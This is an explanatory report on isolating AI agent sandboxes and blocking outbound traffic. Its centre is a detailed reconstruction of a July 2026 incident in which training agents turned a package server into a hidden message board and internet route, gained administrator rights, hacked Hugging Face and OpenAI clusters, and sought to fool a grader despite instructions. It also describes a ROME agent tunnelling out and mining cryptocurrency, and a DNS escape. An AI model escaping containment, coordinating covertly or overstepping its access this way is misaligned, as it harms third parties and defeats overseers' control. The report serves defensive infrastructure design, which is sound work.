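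gVisor needs no hardware support for virtual machines, but each system call takes longer because the Sentry handles it. Long calculations barely slow down. Software builds and package installations, which open thousands of small files, suffer more. Some calls don't work at all. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the Sentry rejects io_uring, a fast way to read and write data, along with a memory feature that kernel exploits often use. That is good for containment but a problem for a lab that wants to train kernel exploitation, because gVisor doesn't contain the Linux kernel that the agent is supposed to attack. ExploitGym's Linux kernel tasks need a virtual machine of some kind.

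### Virtual networks

Customers choose their own private network addresses, so two of them may use the same one. The provider keeps their traffic apart by wrapping each packet in an outer packet that identifies the customer's virtual network. At the other end, the provider's equipment reads this identifier and delivers the original packet only within that network.

On AWS, the Nitro Card adds the wrapping. An attacker with full control of the guest can't change the label without compromising the card or the systems that configure it. Newer cards also encrypt traffic between virtual machines, and AWS reports no loss of speed because dedicated circuits do the encryption.

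Virtual networks separate one customer from another, but they don't by themselves separate a customer's own machines. If a lab puts every run in one virtual network, the provider will deliver packets between any two runs unless the lab adds rules to block them. A virtual network also doesn't stop a machine from contacting the internet. The lab has to restrict internet access separately, preferably outside the sandbox, for the same reason that AWS labels packets outside the guest.

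### Operators and the control plane

An attacker who takes over the provider's control plane does not need to break a hypervisor. The provider's staff are a similar risk, since an intruder could steal an administrator's password.

AWS removed the administrators' login from its Nitro hosts. According to AWS, its staff can maintain a host only through a small set of commands that require authentication, are logged and give no access to customers' data. AWSInsider (2024) reported that the company applies the same rule to data on GPUs. This makes troubleshooting less convenient, because an engineer can't log in to a faulty host and look around.

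Under the principle in AWS's *Passive communications design*, the hosts' components also never open a connection themselves, even to the control plane. They wait for commands, carry them out and return the results. A lab could copy this rule with little effort. If its sandbox hosts never have a reason to open a connection, its security team can treat any attempt as a sign of an intrusion.

NCC Group, a British security consultancy, reviewed Nitro in late 2022 at AWS's request. Redford (2023), in *Public Report*, describes the work as an architecture review, meaning a review of the design. Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, quotes NCC Group as having "found no gaps" that would undermine AWS's claims. But the seven claims it checked mainly concern what AWS's employees and management commands can do, so the review is good evidence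 that AWS's staff can't casually read a customer's data but weak evidence about whether one customer could break into another's virtual machine.

### Where isolation failed

ChaosDB, a flaw in Microsoft's cloud that the security company Wiz disclosed in August 2021, shows how an attacker can bypass the hypervisor. Cosmos DB, a Microsoft database service, had a notebook feature that ran customers' code in containers. Wiz's researchers gained administrator rights in their own container and found that the firewall rules blocking outbound traffic to Microsoft's management services were inside the same container. They deleted the rules, reached those services and obtained certificates that could be used to get the database keys of thousands of other customers.

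The next month, Palo Alto Networks disclosed Azurescape, a vulnerability in a Microsoft service for running containers. Microsoft gave each customer a separate virtual machine but managed many customers' machines through one cluster of Kubernetes, software that assigns containers to machines. A researcher escaped from a container by exploiting an almost five-year-old version of runc, the program that starts containers. The escape gave access only to the researcher's own virtual machine, but the cluster's control plane then sent that machine a credential with excessive rights. The researcher could use the credential to take over the cluster, including other customers' containers.

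AI hosting companies have had similar trouble, because many AI models come in formats that can contain programs. In 2024 Wiz uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face and Replicate, which also hosts models, and ran code on their servers. At Hugging Face, Wiz used the metadata service to get the host's credentials. At Replicate, it found a queue shared by several customers and could have used it to read and change other people's requests to models.

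None of the four cases involved a breach of the hypervisor. These cases may exaggerate how safe hypervisors are, since researchers look where they expect to succeed and a provider might keep a serious hypervisor flaw quiet. Even so, a lab that protects only the sandbox, and not the shared queue, the database or the cluster's management system, would be defending the part that has failed least.

#### The Modal case

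During the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents also took over an application on Modal, which rents out computing power. The application, which a Modal customer had put on the internet, was for CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. It ran code for anyone, without requiring a login. On 9 July the agents shared instructions for exploiting it, ran their first commands on it about five hours later, and had an interactive session with administrator rights by the evening.

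Those rights applied only inside the customer's container. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) quotes Akshat Bubna, Modal's technology chief, who blamed the customer's open endpoint and said Modal's platform "was not compromised in any way". OpenAI's account agrees, but it relies on Modal's confirmation. Neither source describes an attempt by the agents to break out of the container, so the case is little evidence of how well Modal's isolation would resist one.

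The agents had little need to break out of the container, because it gave them a computer outside OpenAI's control with internet access. They used it to send requests to other companies' services, publish results and launch attacks on Hugging Face. They also used stolen credentials to connect it to Hugging Face's private network. Modal had protected its other customers, as tenant isolation is supposed to do, but it had no duty to stop this customer's application from contacting the rest of the internet. An agent that can reach the internet can look for an outside machine to work from, and the lab's firewall doesn't limit where that machine connects.

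### The problem of GPUs

GPUs are harder to share safely than ordinary processors. Around 2019, an AWS engineer said that AWS gave each GPU to only one customer because "no GPUs are designed to be multi-tenant", as Cadence reported. The fast links between GPUs made the problem worse. NVIDIA has since made it possible to divide a GPU into separate hardware slices, but containers using different slices still share a driver in the host's kernel.

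The software that connects containers to GPUs has been a weak point. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit runs with high privileges on the host while it prepares a container. In 2024 and 2025, Wiz found flaws in it that could let a malicious container image escape and take over the host, including any other customers' containers there. The flaws would have mattered much less to a provider that gave each customer a separate virtual machine, because an attacker would have taken over only their own.

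A hacking agent seldom needs a GPU, because its model runs on a separate server. For tasks that do need one, such as training a small model, the safer choice is a full virtual machine with one or more whole GPUs. AWS's hypervisor can assign whole GPUs, but Firecracker is a poor fit because it supports few devices. If the GPUs in a server share fast links, giving the task the entire server means that isolation doesn't depend on those links. This wastes capacity, but the waste should be small if few tasks need GPUs.

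### One microVM for each run

A lab should isolate each run as a cloud provider would isolate a hostile customer. Each run gets its own microVM. The target machine needs its own as well, because the agent is supposed to break into it. Sandboxes should never share a kernel with one another or with the lab's services. OpenAI adopted microVMs for all its research container workloads after the July incident.

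The extra cost of microVMs looks modest next to that of the GPUs that train a large model. At DeepSeek's densities, a training step with 25,000 runs active at once would need about 8 ordinary servers with containers, or 32 with microVMs. Target machines would add to that, and building a browser takes far more memory than a simple exercise. OpenAI's agents attacked their surroundings during ordinary coding and office tasks too, so using microVMs only for tasks labelled as security would save money but leave those other tasks with weaker isolation.

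The host underneath should hold no useful credentials, in case an agent escapes. Some cluster software needs a credential on every host, but the lab can at least limit each credential to that host's own work. In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent stole a worker machine's credential but could see only that machine and its workload, because the cluster rejected its wider requests. Another agent found an account on a compromised worker that could read the secret for a management tool, and used it to list everything in a cluster.

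A lab also has to give each run its own network identity, since a cloud provider's virtual network would otherwise treat all the runs as one customer. Firewall rules can then apply to a single run. These rules belong outside the microVM and, ideally, outside the host too. On 9 July, an agent at OpenAI gained administrator rights on the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through the package server instead.

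## The package server that became a way out at OpenAI

That package server was Artifactory, an artifact store made by the software company JFrog. OpenAI ran it on its own machines. By 9 July, agents at OpenAI had been misusing it for about two months. They had left each other messages on it, reached the internet through it and made themselves its administrators. OpenAI had already rebuilt the server once.

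OpenAI's technical report is the fullest account of the whole period. In it, OpenAI describes its own failures, though it had the security company CrowdStrike check the key findings. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its side. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of runs, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, for much of the reading. Their remit did not include judging OpenAI's safeguards. The evidence for the events of May, June and 19 July therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

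### The intended design

OpenAI's research platform gave each run its own container and controlled the container's network access separately. Agents that needed packages got them from Artifactory. For tasks that involved browsing, OpenAI could add a web cache, which was a forward proxy with centrally enforced rules.

The sandboxes for hacking evaluations had no direct route to the internet, but Artifactory did. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) called this "a highly isolated environment", and by the standards of most companies it probably was. But Artifactory, the exception to the block, was a large and complicated program that every agent could contact.

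Many runs also logged in to Artifactory with the same credential, which let them upload files as well as download them, although installing packages requires only downloading. According to METR, agents could see traces of the packages that other agents had fetched, and some inferred from these that others were using the server.

### Notes in shared storage

The separation between runs failed first. On 8 May, during training, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which linked to Google Drive files the agent couldn't open. The agent tried to reach the files through server-side request forgery against Artifactory. The attempt failed, but in the process the agent wrote a file to the server.

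Four days later, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't access. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note on Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began finding such notes and leaving their own. The shared credential gave all of them permission to write, so they didn't have to exploit any flaw. In *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model*, JFrog concludes that agents can turn even a forgotten upload credential into a shared memory.

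A message board inside the lab was a risk even though nothing on it left the lab, because it let a discovery outlast the run that made it. An agent that finds a weakness normally loses its notes when the trainer deletes its sandbox, and the lesson carries over only if the agent was rewarded for it. With the board, the next agent could start where the last one had stopped, even without that reward.

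### Internet access through permitted services

On 26 May, agents got server-side request forgery to work, helped by information from the board. They made Artifactory send requests to outside addresses they chose.

The web cache failed on the same day, in an unrelated research workload. OpenAI had given these agents web browsing, but the cache also forwarded requests that made changes on other people's sites. The agents found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had left exposed online. They used the tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and then a small proxy application, which they used to run a Google search. Fifteen minutes later, they set up a second proxy through the first. OpenAI found no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack.

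Around this time an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have, but training continued. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that early signals like these should have triggered a response sooner. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws its chronology from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, reports that OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" model on 11 June. The model had access to Artifactory and could read what earlier agents had written there.

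This internal model, which OpenAI never meant to release, later did most of the damage. It was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

### Administrator access

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation found an authentication flaw in Artifactory that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about. The flaw let them turn the shared credential's ordinary rights into administrator rights. Within 25 minutes they had created two administrator accounts, so they no longer depended on the credential OpenAI had given them. Three days later they were running commands on the server through plugins they had installed.

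OpenAI could have stopped this early. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a scan for machines that accept connections. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and worked out that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into the network, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. The agents had gained administrator rights only the evening before, and they kept them for another eight days.

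OpenAI doesn't explain the advice. One plausible reason is that an agent scanning a network during a hacking test looks like it is doing its job, so an alert about the scan is easier to dismiss than it would have been in an ordinary office.

### The outage and the partial repair

The agents were discovered after their activity overloaded the Artifactory server and took it down late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and unfamiliar repositories and plugins. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a new server running about five and a half hours after opening the incident.

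They also removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the functions that contained the authentication flaw, and limited the kinds of requests agents could send. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July.

This closed the way to administrator rights, but Artifactory could still reach the internet. It also still accepted some requests from clients that hadn't logged in, so removing the shared credential achieved less than it seemed to. Starting again with an empty server erased the message board as a side effect. The leaders handling the incident did not know the board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered, even though staff had seen it in late May and again on 27 June.

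The repair appeared to hold at first. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed. But shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents got through and opened the public bug tracker of an open-source project. The earliest of the new evaluation runs in METR's data had started about three hours earlier.

JFrog, which sells the package server software, argues that speed of repair is now the leading factor in security, and credits OpenAI with running a fully patched system within two days of the first security event. But fast patching was of limited use here because the agents were finding flaws that nobody had reported. Removing the server's internet access would have worked against both reported and unreported flaws.

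OpenAI also couldn't erase what the model had learned. The internal model had trained while the message board and the internet route were open, and OpenAI thinks this probably helped it think of using Artifactory as a message board more readily. On 8 July its agents found a new way to leave messages, in folder names. METR counted 53 agents and 1,188 messages on the main board within three hours of the first post.

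### The block that worked

On 9 July, an agent that had taken over its virtual machine tried to connect directly to the internet, and OpenAI's outbound block stopped it. Unlike the firewall rules in the ChaosDB case, the blocking rule was evidently somewhere the agent couldn't change it.

The agents got out through Artifactory, which was allowed to send traffic that the sandbox couldn't. OpenAI's first statement in July had described a longer route, in which agents moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. The August report describes Artifactory's own outgoing requests as the main way out. Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), also identifies the package proxy as one of the agent's main permitted routes to the internet.

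The refused connection could also have served as a warning. A machine that hosts sandboxes has little reason to contact the internet, so one that tries has probably been compromised. OpenAI describes no alert between 5 July and 19 July.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Agents used Modal's customer application as a base to look for a way into Hugging Face. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working access tokens, all with write permission, in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July, and estimates that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents using it joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

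Hugging Face's servers open the datasets that users upload, for instance to show a preview. On 11 July, agents uploaded datasets that exploited two flaws in this step. The first let them read files on the server that processed the dataset, including its credentials, and the second, a template injection, let them run commands there. Much like OpenAI, Hugging Face had a well-connected server that acted on whatever outsiders sent it.

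The first command ran just after 16:00 UTC. In under 13 hours, the agents went from one worker machine to administrator-level or host-level access in several clusters. They ran code on 41 workers, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and messaging platform. One agent also used Artifactory, the package server that carried requests out, to bring a stolen 731-megabyte private file back into OpenAI's environment.

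Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions and concluded that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently linked to ExploitGym or CyberGym. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models, datasets or applications.

#### What the agents wanted

OpenAI and Hugging Face first thought that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the solutions to their tasks. METR examined the agents' reasoning, so its account is a better guide to their motives. It concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right answer to any task. But the benchmark's paper had led them to believe that the grader would also check how they obtained the flag.

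OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags days earlier and received full marks, and attacking Hugging Face didn't raise their scores. A lab therefore can't rely on an agent to stop once it has what it needs for the reward, because the agent may be wrong about what the reward requires.

Instructions did not stop many of the agents either. METR reports that the prompt told agents to use only the intended vulnerability and warned that other approaches would fail. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt. Some agents read the board, recognised the activity as wrong and left, but over 90% of the 533 agents that METR identified as already active on the board joined in.

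#### How it ended

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that an outside process killed them. Other agents carried on and took the private code repositories the following night. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, when OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were behind the attack.

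### Cluster access and detection

Agents also attacked OpenAI's infrastructure. From 9 July, one of them used another unknown flaw to make Artifactory store an altered container image under a trusted name, so that OpenAI's system would load it as the target machine and the task would become easy. OpenAI found no evidence that any run loaded the image, but the attempt suggests that a shared package server can deliver an attack to other sandboxes as well as let one out of a sandbox.

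On 13 July, agents exploited an unsafe deserialisation flaw, in which a program turns incoming data into live objects before checking them. This let them run code on the rebuilt Artifactory and steal the key it used to sign logins. They could then create administrator credentials whenever they liked. They left the key material in a part of the server that anyone on the network could read. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found it and became administrators without repeating the attack.

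At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool detected unusual identity-related requests from Artifactory's cloud roles, and this alert finally led to a full response. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Much of the worst damage to OpenAI's own systems happened during those five and a half hours. By 14:43, agents had used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool. At 15:59 they broke out of Artifactory's container onto the host, and they later gained administrator rights over the cluster.

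Some of the agents' methods were familiar. In the part of the Black Hat talk that Willison transcribes, OpenAI says the agents took cloud credentials from the metadata service and exploited accounts with more permissions than they needed. The credentials also let the agents create load balancers, which pass internet traffic to internal machines. These might have exposed part of the research platform to the public.

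OpenAI says that the incident didn't affect customer data or its products.

#### Recognising its own attack

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On 20 July, responders investigating the Artifactory alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again to have them cancelled. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack and had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

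OpenAI might have caught the attack sooner if it had monitored the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. It already did this in many of its training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is credible, because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made the estimate with a newer system and after it knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the people who received the 27 June alert had understood it.

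Part of the trouble was how OpenAI classified the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first treated it mainly as a security matter and only later as a case of models resorting to forbidden strategies on hard tasks. A security team that repairs a server after an intrusion normally expects the intruder to be gone, but OpenAI restarted the model responsible the next day, in tens of thousands of copies.

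### What training had rewarded

OpenAI reviewed millions of runs to find where the behaviour came from. In the training run where probing outside the task became more common, agents probed most when a tool or connection they expected was missing or broken.

One agent had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site with a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had administrator rights, and used them to take control of the machine and change the time. The post now had the right time, so the grader gave the reward.

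The overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed about the same during the run, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those passing data to another agent, rose sharply. OpenAI suspects this came from training on tasks where agents are supposed to collaborate. In the July evaluations, agents were more likely to use the message board when they had a larger reasoning budget, and most of the tasks they discussed there were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved.

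Reinforcement is a likely cause of the increase in probing, since the behaviour was sometimes rewarded. But OpenAI has not reported a comparison run without those rewards, and it says only that they "may have contributed" to what the model did in July. A model might also probe more often as it becomes more capable and its probing succeeds more, even without the rewards.

Whatever the exact cause, a gap in a training network does lasting harm if agents find it before the lab does. Closing the gap protects the network but doesn't remove the habit of exploiting it from the model's weights. The lab therefore has to decide whether it can still trust the model, whereas after an evaluation it could close the gap and start again with the same model.

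### Containment

OpenAI decided that it couldn't. By 23 July it had shut down the workloads that it knew used the internal model's family and locked away the weights, but on 29 July it found one more version still running. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives.

The network measures came faster. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had used for messages. The same day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and began requiring microVMs. It also initially denied all outbound traffic from research sandboxes, cut the private links between the sandboxes and the web cache, and stopped anyone from creating internet-facing load balancers. It blocked access to Artifactory and later removed it from the platform. Responders also rebuilt the compromised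 cluster, which is safer than trying to find everything an intruder has left behind.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and that many hacking-related workloads were still waiting in mid-August to meet a tougher standard. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The incident was one reason for these delays. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

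### The new architecture

OpenAI's new design assumes that agents will sometimes take over a sandbox, a server or even a whole cluster, and tries to leave them few ways out from there. The table pairs the main changes with the failures they address.

| What failed | What OpenAI announced |
|---|---|
| Containers that shared a kernel with their host | Virtual-machine sandboxes for all high-risk or untrusted code |
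| An outbound block with a way round it | Two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster |
| A package server with its own internet access | No direct or indirect internet access for high-risk workloads; supporting services isolated, restricted or replaced |
| Credentials that let agents open new routes | Controls that stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries |
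| Chain-of-thought monitoring that didn't cover the evaluations | Monitoring of all training and evaluation with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| On-call staff who saw no need to stop a run | For the most severe alerts, a pause unless responders can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |

The last change may matter as much as any of the network controls. Responders to a severe alert now need a reason to let an evaluation continue, whereas on 27 June somebody would have needed a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also building tools to halt every run of a given kind at once, and to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the alert.

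The cached internet service may be a weak point in the network design. High-risk workloads may still use it for certain tasks, and other workloads may get permission to fetch live pages through it. If both groups used the same server, a hacking agent could contact a program with its own internet access, as it could with Artifactory. Giving the high-risk workloads a separate copy of the cache with no outside connection would be much safer. OpenAI does not specify in its description which of these it has built.

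OpenAI described much of this in August as work in progress. It plans to have its own models attack the boundaries continuously, because a few unrelated changes can make a safe configuration unsafe. OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the original sandbox before the incident, but the flaws that let the agents out were in a service that the sandbox relied on.

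## Blocking outbound traffic at independent layers

A lab can back up an outbound block like the one that held at OpenAI on 9 July by placing default-deny rules at several points between a sandbox and the internet. An agent that gets past one rule then still has to get past another.

### From the sandbox to the gateway

When a program in a sandbox tries to open a website, a well-defended cluster can block the connection at four layers: a rule at the sandbox, the cluster's network policy, the routing table of the subnet (a range of addresses within the network), and a firewall at the gateway, where the lab's network meets the internet.

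| Layer | What it can check | What it misses | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule at the sandbox | Which run sent the packet, and where the packet is going | Everything, once an agent controls the host | Administrators of the host |
| Cluster network policy | Which workload sent the packet | Programs that use the host's own network connection; usually the names of websites | Anyone who can edit policies or workload labels in the cluster |
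| Subnet with no route outward | The destination address only | Machines inside the network that can reach the internet themselves | Anyone with cloud credentials that cover routing |
| Gateway firewall | All traffic that crosses the gateway, often including the website's name | Traffic that leaves some other way; the contents of encrypted connections | Ideally a separate team, working in a separate cloud account |

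The rule at the sandbox is the most precise because it can differ for each run. A hacking run may contact only its practice target, while a coding run on the same host may also contact the package server. The rule has to sit outside the microVM and cover both IPv4 and IPv6. Administrators sometimes block IPv4 and forget that the machine also has an IPv6 address.

Many large clusters assign work with Kubernetes, which lets a workload contact any destination unless a network policy covers it. Blocking traffic by default therefore requires a policy that covers every workload and permits no destinations. Further policies then add the few connections that each task needs. Standard policies can only add permissions, so one careless policy can allow traffic that none of the others permit. Kubernetes also relies on a separate network plugin to enforce policies. If the plugin doesn't support them,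 Kubernetes still accepts the policies, but they don't block any traffic.

Most plugins enforce the policies on the host where the workload runs. An agent that breaks out of its microVM onto the host could therefore switch off both the sandbox rule and the cluster policy, even though a diagram would show them as separate layers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) reports that the company had its strongest models attack its own containment, and that they combined several flaws to escape from a virtual machine and run code on the host.

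The subnet instead blocks traffic by having no route to the internet. Its routing table lists where to send packets for each range of addresses, and packets for outside addresses are dropped because no entry matches them. In a cloud, an agent with full control of the host can't change this table from the host, because the provider's equipment holds it.

Some supporting services still need outbound access, for instance to fetch new packages, and the gateway firewall controls their traffic. It should apply default deny to these services as strictly as to the sandboxes. In July, agents used Artifactory to contact a bug tracker, a public web-testing service and a website that takes screenshots of other sites. A gateway that let Artifactory contact only a short list of package registries would have blocked all three, but it would not have stopped misuse of those registries.

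An encrypted web connection usually begins with the site's name unencrypted, so the firewall can compare the name with its allowlist. The program making the connection supplies that name and could give a false one, so the firewall should also check that the destination address belongs to the site. For approved connections, OpenAI is adding intrusion detection, checks for data theft and alerts on unusual volumes of traffic.

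### The ROME case

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba built ROME, a model for coding and other multi-step tasks. During training, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall, which ran outside the sandboxes, reported a burst of policy violations from the training servers. The agent's traffic included attempts to probe the internal network and activity that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

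The team first suspected a misconfigured egress rule or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the outbound traffic coincided with particular attempts in which the agent was calling tools and executing code. The model's logs showed that the agent had started those actions itself.

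In one instance, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel from a cloud machine to an outside address without being prompted to. This is an encrypted connection that lets the outside computer reach into the network. Rules against incoming connections don't stop it because it starts from inside. The agent also mined cryptocurrency, again unprompted, on GPUs that the team had set aside for training.

ROME's sandbox manager has its own egress control, a small proxy that enforces a network policy for each sandbox. Since the tunnel worked, that control must have been off, too permissive or open to a bypass. The firewall issued an alert but evidently did not prevent the tunnel either. An outer layer that only detects is still worth having, because without the alert the team might have kept losing computing time without knowing why.

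Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) brought the case to a wider audience. The paper itself calls the behaviour a side effect of reinforcement learning. It gives good evidence of who made the connections but much weaker evidence of why, since matching timestamps can't show what the agent gained from mining.

In response, the team added security scenarios to its training data, along with example runs in which the agent acts safely. This training may reduce escape attempts, but it does not close the route out. A lab that trains agents to hack has even less reason to rely on it, because the lab is teaching the skills that an escape requires.

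### Paths that default deny often leaves open

#### Name lookups

A machine on a subnet with no route to the internet can usually still look up public domain names. Cloud providers offer a DNS server at an address inside each customer's network. If that server has no stored answer for a name, it queries the outside server responsible for the name and returns the result. Anyone can register a domain and run the server responsible for it, so a machine with no internet connection can exchange short messages with an outsider by hiding them in DNS queries and responses. On AWS, a virtual machine's ordinary firewall rules, called security groups, don't apply to its traffic with the provider's DNS server.

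According to 机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), an account in the Chinese technology press, an internal OpenAI model reached an outside chatbot during training on 20 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face incident. The model was doing an ordinary search task in which it had to identify a person from biographical details and clues in a blog. The task's search tool found no match, so the model tried other search engines and then looked for other ways to connect. It found a gap in the filtering of name lookups and reached the chatbot through it.

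Although nobody had asked it to test the network, the model asked the chatbot for the capital of France and got the right answer, according to APPSO's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026). It then sent the clues but never identified the person.

Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for about two and a half more hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS* reports that OpenAI then paused work with tools on its most capable models. Training stopped for 11 days.

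A sandbox rarely needs to look up public domain names. The lab can turn off the provider's DNS server and run one that answers only for the machines a task uses and never forwards queries. For a simple task, it can list the few names and addresses in a file in the sandbox and provide no DNS server. Blocking the port that DNS normally uses isn't enough, because lookups can also travel as web traffic. In July, agents at OpenAI used a relay for web-based DNS lookups to map Hugging Face's database servers.

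#### Private links and shared storage

Removing the internet route can cut machines off from cloud services they need, such as the storage that holds disk images. Cloud providers offer private links that carry this traffic without crossing the internet. But a private link to storage normally reaches the whole storage service, and customers' folders share the same addresses. A firewall rule that allows the service therefore allows traffic to every customer's folders, including an outsider's.

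Agents look for outside storage. From 9 to 13 July, agents at OpenAI stored attack files and stolen credentials in a stranger's account on a public artifact store, using a password or key they found after it had leaked onto the internet.

An endpoint policy closes the gap by setting conditions on the private link itself. It should require that the folder belongs to the lab and that the lab issued the credential in the request. On AWS, a new link permits everything by default, so the lab has to write these conditions. They can also block legitimate requests. For example, AWS's registry for container images keeps the images' layers in storage that AWS owns, so a policy that permits only the lab's folders will stop images from loading until somebody adds an exception. The exception should name only that location, since a broader one would reopen the gap.

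#### Peered networks

Two private networks are peered when their owner joins them so that machines in one can contact machines in the other. This traffic doesn't normally pass through the gateway firewall. AWS doesn't let a machine send packets out through a peered network's internet connection. But a proxy or build server in the peered network can make its own internet requests, and an agent may be able to use it the way agents used Artifactory. The sandbox network should have no peering with the lab's office or general research networks. If a connection is unavoidable, it should lead to a single service rather than a whole network.

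#### Time, logging and login services

Administrators sometimes allow outbound traffic to every address on the port for time services, because computers need an accurate clock. Cloud providers usually run a time service that machines can use without an internet connection, so the lab can keep that port closed to the outside.

Logging and metrics are harder because their purpose is to carry information out of the sandbox network. OpenAI's attacking models found flaws or configuration mistakes in nearly all the permitted services for metrics, logging and authentication, which gave the models limited internet access. APPSO reports that in one test, an agent used a permitted connection to a metrics service to reach a login interface that should have been off limits. It then made the interface fetch outside addresses, which is server-side request forgery again.

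These results come from deliberately harsh tests in which OpenAI gave the agents full control of a host, the source code and the configuration. The results show that the routes existed but don't measure how often an ordinary run would find them. Still, nearly every permitted service was a way out, so a lab should permit as few as it can.

The lab can reduce the risk by having an internal collector fetch logs from the host, so that the sandbox never opens a connection to the logging system. A different machine, which no sandbox can contact, can then forward the logs to an outside company if necessary.

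#### New load balancers

An internet-facing load balancer lets outside computers open connections into the network. Most firewalls automatically permit replies on connections they have accepted, so an agent that creates such a load balancer could send data to an outside computer without breaking any outbound rule, as long as the outside computer opens the connection. No packet rule would have stopped the agents at OpenAI from creating load balancers on 19 July, because they were changing the network itself.

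### Who can rewrite the rules

All four layers are settings, and the control plane stores or applies most of them. Instead of defeating the firewall, an agent with the right credential can add a route, join two networks, loosen an endpoint policy or start a new machine with a public address.

The lab should give workloads no credentials that can do any of this. By default, though, Kubernetes places a credential for its control plane in every workload. The lab can turn this off, and it should also block the network path from the sandbox to the control plane, in case an agent finds a credential elsewhere.

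Some people and systems still need administrator rights, and an agent may steal their credentials. The major cloud providers let a customer group its accounts into an organisation and set rules for all of them at the organisation level. AWS calls these rules service control policies. They set an upper limit on what anyone in an account may do, so even the account's administrator can't take a forbidden action. For a sandbox account, the lab could forbid new internet gateways, new peering, public addresses and internet-facing load balancers. Such a rule would have prevented the agents on 19 July from creating theirs, whatever rights the stolen credentials carried within the account.

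These rules govern requests to the control plane, not packets, so an existing route keeps working after the lab forbids new ones. On AWS, they also don't apply to the organisation's management account, from which the lab sets them. Labs should run no workloads in that account and use its credentials as rarely as possible.

Many companies describe their networks in code and use an automated deployment system to apply each change. That system's credential may be able to rewrite every layer at once. On 19 July, agents used a machine they had compromised to take tokens for the system that builds and deploys software for OpenAI's sandbox platform. They then tested what rights they had over identity management and the code that defines the infrastructure. The gateway firewall should therefore have its own deployment system, administrators and cloud account, and a second person should approve any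 change that opens a path outward.

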